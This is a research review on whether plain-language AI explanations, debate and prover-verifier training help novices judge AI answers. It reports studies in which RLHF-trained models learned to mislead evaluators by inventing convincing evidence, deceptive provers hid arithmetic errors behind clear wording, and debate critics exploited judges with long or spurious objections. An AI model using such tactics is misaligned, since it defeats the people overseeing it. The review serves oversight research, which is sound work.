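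Li and colleagues also describe how information can get lost between a model's internal activity and its users. The model generates raw reasoning, the developer may summarize it, and the user may see only a final explanation. They argue that a summary can leave out uncertainty and revised conclusions, and that the final explanation may favor clarity or persuasion over accuracy, but they did not test these later steps. A plain-language requirement applies to the final explanation, so it can't restore anything lost earlier. Specialists could look for these losses by comparing the explanation with the raw reasoning. But as Palod and colleagues point out, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show users the raw reasoning, so people outside those companies usually can't make the comparison.

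## People judging AI answers when two sides argue

A plain explanation can leave out an important condition, and a novice usually doesn't know enough to ask about it. An opponent who knows the subject might bring it up, as in court. Researchers test whether having an opponent helps by comparing debate between two AIs with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, to a judge who may question it.

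Suppose a patient with symptoms tests positive on the screening test, and the judge must decide whether the chance of disease is about 15% or about 89%. In a consultancy, an AI defending 15% could write, "Most positive results are false alarms. Of every 100 people who test positive, only about 15 are sick." The judge may ask questions, but probably wouldn't ask about symptoms. In a debate, the opponent would reply, "That figure is for the general population, where one person in 100 has the disease. Among patients with these symptoms, 30 in 100 have it. Test 1,000 of them and you get 270 correct alarms and 35 false ones." Both arguments are short and plain, but the judge now knows that the first left out the symptoms, and can work out the 89% from the second. The judge still can't check the 30 in 100, and the other side could deny it.

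In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that debate should reward honesty as long as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A refutation only works if the judge can follow it, which is a good reason to want plain language in a debate.

### The early experiments

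The experiment by Bowman and colleagues had no opponent. People chatted with an unreliable AI assistant to answer multiple-choice questions, some from specialist exams and some about a story of 5,000 words that they had only five minutes to read. Average accuracy was as follows:

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone (best method) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
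| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |

Participants cross-examined the assistant, for example by asking about each option separately and restarting the conversation in between to see whether it contradicted itself. But each task had only four participants, after the researchers excluded one from each who had done very well without help. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which real supervisors don't. On the exam questions where the four were collectively most confident, their combined answer was wrong 19% of the time.

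Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed these data and found that people did worse on exam questions when they had longer conversations with the assistant. They suggest that participants did well partly by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the assistant when they didn't. That works only while people know things the AI doesn't, and it requires no skill at judging explanations. (People may also have talked longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern.)

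The first debate experiments were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges 90 seconds with a long story. Quotations picked out by someone who had read the story made judges more accurate, but adding written arguments for both answers did not improve accuracy further. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) allowed up to five minutes and added counter-arguments. Judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% with arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not significant.

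Michael and colleagues then hid the story from the judge altogether. Their debaters were people, many from New York University's debate team, who had read the story and could show the judge short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, accuracy did not differ between the two formats. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) later found that judges who could not see the text were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, even with AI debaters. Judges' accuracy rose when the debaters were more persuasive but fell when the consultants were.

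The hidden text matters because judges who can't search the story for evidence themselves depend on what the debaters show them. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge started within five percentage points of even odds, so judges had a lot of room to improve. Michael and colleagues also used an easier baseline, comparing debate with a consultant who was wrong half the time, while Parrish's group compared it with no arguments at all.

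The genuine quotations probably also helped, because debaters could quote selectively but could not invent quotations. In the screening example, the equivalent would be software confirming that the 30 in 100 figure came from a real study. People reading a chatbot's answer rarely have that assurance.

Hearing both sides may matter more than hearing them respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that the judge got 56.7% of hard questions right after reading one one-sided case, 62.0% after two separate one-sided cases, and 65.7% after debates between trained models.

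### What a single adviser does to acceptance

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19. Their 68 judges, half skeptical of mainstream views on the disease, completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies with GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

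The published figures also show how the consultant affected judges' acceptance of right and wrong answers. The table gives the share of judges who agreed with the consultant's answer before and after the conversation. The d′ and c values are this report's own calculations.

| | Agreed when the consultant was right (H) | Agreed when the consultant was wrong (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 62% | 39% | 0.58 | −0.01 |
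| After | 84% | 63% | 0.67 | −0.66 |

Plain version A had almost exactly this effect in the hypothetical trial. The consultant cited sources and answered the judges' questions, but it persuaded about as many of them when it was wrong as when it was right. The judges therefore became much more lenient and hardly any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Judges in a debate can't accept both answers, so persuading them to be more lenient in general would help neither side. That may be the main advantage of having an opponent.

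Judges who already held mainstream views became 7.5 percentage points less accurate after consultancy, while skeptical judges became 5 points more accurate. Debate made both groups about 7 points more accurate.

### Short arguments on unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing plain explanations when they are challenged. The study had 507 participants and covered ten scientific and technological topics, such as nuclear fusion, black hole images and mirror-image molecules. Each participant chose between two statements about a topic, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, a limit meant to keep people's attention.

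In one debate, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government had funded research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. The debater defending the false statement made the plausible-sounding argument that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist", but its opponent had pointed out that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, began carrying passengers in 1976. A consultant defending the false statement would have had no reason to mention Concorde.

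Accuracy rose significantly with debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, and fell from 51.25% to 48.75% with consultancy. These figures overstate the benefit of debate because the two groups had different starting accuracy. A group that starts at 41.3% would gain almost nine points on average by answering with coin tosses. The final scores were only nine points apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of 92 and 80 people.

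The comparison is fairer if we count the people who changed their minds. Two more groups read the same kind of debate and then discussed it, so the table includes their answers from just before the discussion. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

| What people saw | People | Right before | Right after | Gave up a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
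|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 |
| Debate (later discussed with other people) | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 7 of 66 | 21 of 61 |
| Debate (later discussed with two AI models) | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 14 of 53 | 18 of 52 |

Across the three debate groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. About ten points is therefore a better estimate of the benefit than 16, and with 324 people, a gain of that size is very unlikely to be chance. People corrected wrong answers about as often after debates (35%) as after consultancies (41%), but they gave up only 16% of their right answers after debates, compared with 44% after consultancies. So the opponent helped mainly by keeping people from abandoning a right answer when they heard a wrong argument. In the COVID-19 study, judges with mainstream views also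 switched from right to wrong less often in debates (8.6%) than in consultancies (22.9%).

Consultancy also raised people's confidence the most, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, although their accuracy did not improve. Debate raised confidence from 58 to 68. People could question the consultant but could only read the debate, so being able to ask questions did not make up for the lack of an opponent.

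Carro and colleagues also tested whether debates taught people anything general about a topic. When people answered a different question about the same topic after the debate, 58.4% were right, which was not significantly better than chance. Discussing the debate with other people didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Accuracy was higher, at 65.3%, when the judgments of three people were combined, with more weight given to the more confident ones.

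The false statements in this study were often badly wrong. Some, for instance, implied that no one had ever confirmed a planet outside the solar system, which a single well-known fact could refute. Mistakes in real expert answers are usually subtler. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no experts in these fields checked them.

AI judges had mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not significant) and that of Google's small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and the larger models already knew most of the answers. These results are another reason not to use AI judges to predict how novices will respond.

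### When one side argues in a more impressive style

Debate can fail if judges respond to how the sides argue instead of what they argue. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, by adding needless jargon, making them longer, using faulty logic or relying on first impressions. They rewrote the correct and incorrect sides equally often.

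The rewriting moved verdicts toward the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The separate estimates were less certain:

| Manipulation | Shift toward the manipulated side (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Added length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| First impressions | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Needless jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
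| Faulty logic | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

None of the four was significant on its own, so the study doesn't establish that jargon sways judges in a debate. The estimate is still plausible, given how jargon affected lay readers in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments. If it is right, requiring both sides to write plainly would remove this advantage but not the others, which look at least as large.

The average effect may not apply to ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges toward the manipulated side and none away from it. Manipulations selected this way may be more persuasive than the jargon or padding an AI would normally produce.

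Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap is much larger than the effect of any manipulation, but there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, and the two in which the correct side spoke first may just have been easier. Overall accuracy was about 52%, so plausible arguments for both sides left people close to guessing.

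People who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it less often than others (48% against 63%). However, they identified it after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Among people who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Telling people to look for such evidence might help, but this result can't show that it would, because better judges may look for it anyway.

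### When the evaluator already knows the AI's answer

In most of these experiments, judges didn't know which answer the AI would have given if asked directly. A real evaluator usually knows that answer and probably expects it to be right. Recchia and colleagues studied this situation by telling people that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In the first experiment, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, with help from GPT-3.5. Half of them read the model's arguments for both possible answers before chatting with it. They were 73% accurate, compared with 69% for the others, which was not a significant improvement. Anyone who always accepted the model's answer would have scored 75%.

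But the model is usually right, so overall accuracy mostly reflects how often people agree with it. People who had read both arguments moved less toward the model's answer and were more accurate when it was wrong. The researchers had not planned to compare accuracy on the model's wrong answers, so that result needs repeating. Still, single explanations that argued both for and against an answer also seemed to help people reject wrong answers.

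In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research, even when the answer was wrong. Neither paying them $15 for each correct judgment nor giving them a list of points to check, written by GPT-4, prevented this.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes. They suggest that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation, because the questions GPT-4 got wrong may also have been ones on which websites mislead people.

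Plain language could make this problem worse. Someone who reads the 90% answer to the screening question can easily confirm that the test detects 90 of every 100 sick people. This makes them more confident in the answer, even though the error is in a part of the explanation they didn't check. An opponent could direct them to that part.

### What this means for plain language

Carro and colleagues' debates show that short arguments can help lay people correct their mistakes when someone contests them. They don't show whether the arguments worked because they were short or easy to read, since every debater had the same word limit and nobody read a technical version. Liu and colleagues added jargon to one side but didn't compare debates where both sides wrote plainly with debates where both wrote technically.

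A direct test would add plain and technical debates to the proposed comparison of plain and technical explanations. If plain wording mainly makes people more lenient, it should lead them to accept more answers, both right and wrong, when only one AI argues, and do little harm in the debates. If it also helps people follow a refutation, it should make them more accurate in the debates.

Even a good opponent won't restore everything that a plain version leaves out. Debaters mention a missing condition when it helps their side, and a 100-word limit forces them to leave things out too. If the study behind the screening test was too small to support either 15% or 89%, neither debater would gain by saying so, and the judge would choose between two numbers presented with confidence. Debates that require plain language could therefore also require each side to state the main weakness in its own evidence.

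## Models trained to convince or to be checked

In most of the experiments so far, people's verdicts did not affect how the AI explained its next answer. When developers train a model on those verdicts, it adapts to whatever the evaluators reward. Instructing a model to use plain language can therefore have a different effect from training it to do so.

Suppose a patient with symptoms tests positive on the screening test, and an AI system must explain how likely it is that they have the disease. A novice evaluator rates the clarity of each explanation from 1 to 7:

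| Explanation | Clarity |
|---|---|
| "It depends on how common the disease is among people with these symptoms. If 30 in 100 have it, the chance is about 89%. If 10 in 100 have it, the chance is about 67%." | 4 |
| "About 89%. Of 1,000 patients with these symptoms, 300 have the disease. The test correctly flags 270 of them and wrongly flags 35 of the others." | 5 |
| "About 15%. The disease is rare, so most positive results are false alarms." | 7 |

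The third explanation ignores the symptoms, which are the difficult part of the question. This makes it the clearest explanation, but it also makes the answer wrong.

Suppose that one in five of the system's explanations ignores the symptoms, and that evaluators always rate these as the clearest. For each question, the developer collects four explanations and trains the system to imitate the one rated clearest. The chance that at least one of the four ignores the symptoms is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, so after one round of training 59% of the explanations ignore them. After a second round, 97% do. Real training is messier, because models imitate imperfectly and some evaluators would notice the problem. Nobody in this example wanted the symptoms left out. Instructing the system to write plainly, without this training, might have left the share at one in five.

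### Training for approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on human approval has this kind of effect. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the reading questions, they tried two rewards, one from a model trained to imitate people's judgments of similar arguments and one from a model trained to imitate users' general preferences between chatbot replies. They had too few human ratings of programs to do the same, so they rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, which is roughly how their evaluators checked programs.

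People then judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Answers misjudged | Wrong answers accepted |
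|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at either task, but people accepted their wrong answers more often. The acceptance rate for wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming (the paper's headline figures write these as percentages), a relative increase of about 60% in both cases.

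These figures also suggest that people became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient. Accepting another wrong answer adds one approval and one mistake, while accepting another right answer adds an approval and removes a mistake. For programs, approvals rose by 14.3 points and mistakes by 14.4, so if the share of correct programs stayed the same, nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. With the first reading reward, mistakes rose by much more than approvals, so people must also have rejected more right answers. This is worse than plain version A in the hypothetical trial, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

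Wen and colleagues also found that, before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to catch. After training, it argued consistently for the wrong option, invented more convincing evidence and made subtler logical errors. A rule requiring clear, coherent explanations would have encouraged at least the first of these changes.

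The programs, by contrast, became harder to read, so evaluators relied on running a few tests of their own, which the trained model's wrong programs tended to pass. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. A readability rule might have helped, because the evaluators could then have looked for the mistake in the code.

People given more than three minutes for a passage of several thousand words might have caught more errors. The models were also small, even for 2024. But the flawed reward seems to have been the cause, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the answers improved and the wrong ones misled people far less often. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a newer model and feedback from an AI judge instead of humans (RLAIF). As training went on,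 the judge gave the model's solutions higher scores, but fewer of them were correct.

### Training against a judge that learns

Rewarding a model only for correctness can make its solutions harder to judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a model at OpenAI this way on grade-school math problems. It got many more problems right, but it began to solve each one in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

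Kirchner and colleagues therefore tried to train for checkability, which they define by two properties:

- Completeness: a helpful "prover" gives correct solutions, and a weaker "verifier" accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover of the same kind that is trying to fool it.

Perfect checkability would mean accepting all of the helpful prover's solutions and none of the wrong ones. No real model or person achieves this, so the researchers aimed for high acceptance of right solutions and low acceptance of wrong ones. The training works in rounds:

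1. A small model, the verifier, learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. In the main experiment it had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power.
2. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the deceptive role, it earns a reward for solutions that are incorrect and convince the verifier.
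3. A new verifier trains on solutions from all the earlier rounds, including the deceptive ones that worked, and the prover then has to convince this better-prepared verifier.

The deceptive solutions became subtler. An early one, to a problem about how many glasses of lemonade a man has left, contained rambling remarks about his relatives and his lack of direction in life. A later one worked out the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. It explained every step in plain words but gave 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. As a result, it had two roommates buying four gallons instead of three and paying $100 each instead of $75. Anyone who does the division will find the mistake, which the plain wording doesn't reveal.

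To test whether the training also helped people, Kirchner and colleagues had 75 contractors judge solutions from different rounds, again with 45 seconds each. About half the solutions were correct, so contractors could not raise their scores by accepting everything. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately when the solutions came from later rounds. Solutions from the end of training were about as easy to judge as those from before it, and far more of them were correct. The training therefore seems to have preserved people's ability to judge solutions rather than improved it beyond its starting level.

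The evidence that people can resist the deceptive solutions is much weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten people, who became less accurate as the deceptive prover improved. They judged the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. Still, a decline would make sense, because each new verifier learned from the tricks that had fooled the last one, while the people got no such training or feedback on whether their judgments were right.

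The training also depends on the verifier's ability. When the verifier was ten times smaller than usual, the prover produced degenerate text, and when it was as large as the prover, the prover's solutions were hard for people to judge. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very weak verifier may be unable to check anything, though poor settings could also explain the failure. Developers also need to know the right answers to the training problems. For questions that nobody can yet answer reliably, they would have to hope that training on easier problems carries over.

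### Solving first, translating afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues found that their checkable prover solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, a drop they call the "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the scores at about 60% for the checkable prover and 80% for the other. Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the tax by letting one model reason without having to be easy to follow and training a second to turn the result into something people can check.

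Kim and Lee tried this on similar math problems. They trained a "solver" only to be correct, then left it unchanged. A "translator" learned to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a small verifier would find them convincing, while keeping the final answer. In its deceptive role, the translator was given the right answer and argued for a different one. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were right. A single model trained by a method similar to Kirchner's got 22.3% right.

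That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the single model had no chance to reason before it wrote its proof, as Kim and Lee acknowledge. They observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but they ran no trial with people to test whether anyone could judge them better.

This method is the closest in this line of research to a plain-language requirement, since both require a translation. It also trains a verifier on deceptive translations. A translator rewarded only for clarity could omit the one step a checker needs without losing any reward. Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it keeps the solver's final answer, even if it replaces the solver's reasoning entirely.

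### Training models to explain themselves

Developers can also train a model to explain its own behavior. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., August 2026) tested whether this training helps an observer predict what the model will do. The researchers first had an AI investigator look for odd behavior and change the prompt to find the cause. In one case, a model asked to explain code that picks random numbers misstated the possible range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

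Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to write explanations based on thousands of such investigations. They then gave other AI models, called simulators, a conversation and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would change the trained model's behavior. Explanations written before training made no difference to the simulators' predictions. Those written afterward helped the weaker simulators but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

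A weak simulator probably predicts so badly on its own that even an unreliable explanation improves its guesses, while a strong one already predicts well from the conversation and can only do worse by believing a mistake. If novices are like the weak simulators, explanations with frequent errors might still help them on average, but no people took part. Knowing that an explanation helps on average also wouldn't show a novice which claims to reject.

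In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) got much better results by rewarding a model when its explanation matched its behavior. The model stated rules for when it would refuse a request, and the researchers compared these rules with its responses. After the training, a separate AI auditor that read the rules predicted refusals correctly 92% of the time, up from 36%. The results may be better partly because a general rule about refusals is easier to state than the cause of an odd mistake. The reward also differed. Karvonen's models learned to imitate reports about their behavior, while the model in this study lost reward whenever its responses contradicted what it had said.

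### Training through debate

When a judge can't be retrained, an opponent might still keep the model honest. Kenton and colleagues had one model act as both solver and critic on competition-style math problems. The solver wrote a solution, and the critic argued that it was wrong. A weaker AI judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

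With debate, the share of correct solutions peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when the judge saw only the solution. Training on the true answers, which gives a rough upper limit, reached 77.3%. The gain from debate is small, but accuracy also held up through many more training steps with a critic, whereas it fell after its peak without one. This stability matters when nobody has the right answers, because the developer can't tell when to stop training.

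The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs its criticisms grew much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge preferred long texts. Limiting criticisms to 150 words stopped this, but also prevented the critic from explaining some objections clearly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to such exploitation unless developers restrict the players. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate but critics learned to win with spurious objections.

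A plain-language requirement might include a word limit, which improved training here by removing an easy way to impress the judge. The limit would not have prevented short spurious objections. Carro and colleagues call judge exploitation an open problem and suggest using several judges, since a trick that works on one may not work on the others.

Debate also needs a critic that is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that a critic improved weak judges' verdicts in three of five pairings of models, and only where the critic had this advantage. That study did not train the models, and the judges in both studies were AI systems. It is unknown whether a critic trained on a novice's verdicts would learn to inform or exploit the novice.

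### Readable and checkable

An explanation is readable if a person can follow its sentences, and checkable if it lets them verify the answer, however the model found it. Anyone can judge readability from the text alone. Checkability is harder to judge because it also depends on how convincing an explanation someone could write for a wrong answer. For example, a patient who reads "most positive results are false alarms" can't tell from that sentence whether someone could have written an equally clear one to support a wrong figure.

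Zhang and colleagues analyze this mathematically by treating a conversation with an AI system as an interactive proof, in which a limited verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. They set limits on the chance of accepting a false claim and the chance of rejecting a true one. These chances correspond to F and 1 − H in the earlier notation, but the limit on false acceptance must hold for every false claim and every strategy the AI might use, not just on average.

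The evaluator carries out one check at a time, rejects the claim if a check fails, and accepts it after enough checks have passed. Let q be the greatest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and c the lowest chance that the evaluator does the check correctly. The greatest chance that a false claim passes is then:

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

After n such checks, the chance that a false claim has passed them all is at most q̄ⁿ. In the conference schedule example, one of 100 requirements is broken, so checking one at random misses the fault 99% of the time (q = 0.99). Bringing the chance of accepting the faulty schedule below 5% takes 332 passed checks if the organizer does 90% of checks correctly (q̄ = 0.991), and 299 even if the organizer never makes a mistake.

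In this model, plain language can raise c by making each check easier to do correctly, but it can't lower q, which depends on what the check tests. Zhang and colleagues therefore use requests for clarification to choose the next check, and don't count the answers as evidence that the claim is true.

More checks also give true claims more chances to fail. If every mistake by the organizer led to rejection, a faultless schedule would have almost no chance of surviving 300 checks. Better checks can solve this. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to verify the product of two matrices (tables of numbers) with the same total effort. The person can multiply the matrices again, or run five quick random tests, each of which catches a wrong product at least half the time:

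| Method | Chance of accepting a wrong product | Chance of accepting a right product |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply again | At most 6.2% | At least 93.8% |
| Five quick tests | At most 3.3% | At least 91.1% |

If the evaluator wants at most 5% false acceptances and 10% false rejections, only the five tests are guaranteed to meet both limits. But the calculation rests on assumptions about how reliably people do each task, and Zhang and colleagues have not tested it on people.

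They did run simulations in which one AI model questioned another without any prescribed checks. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 deliberately defended wrong answers to graduate-level science questions, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6% of them, or 9% when Sonnet was told that its questioner was a weaker model. On harder questions, where Sonnet was not trying to deceive, asking questions didn't help Haiku because it could no longer tell a good reply from a bad one. It accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers and only 25% of its right ones.

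### A proof that nobody has to follow

An argument can be checkable without being readable, and mathematics offers an extreme case. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

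The first version of the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis had 17 million lines. Nobody could have read it in a day, but nobody needed to because computers could check it. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed both this version and a 76,000-line version that followed five days later, using separate computer checks. A lay explanation can tell people what the hypothesis means and why mathematicians care about it, but an equally good one could have accompanied a failed proof. The shorter version still gives mathematicians who want to learn from the argument a better chance of following it.

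People still have to read the statement that the computer checked. Zhang and colleagues point out that a formal proof may establish something other than what the original words meant. Checking for such a mismatch takes comparatively little work for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians agree on what it says and can write it in a few lines of Lean.

Few of the answers that novice evaluators judge can be checked entirely by computer. Lean could verify that the screening test's three percentages imply a 15% chance of disease, but it can't check the percentages themselves, which come from studies of patients.
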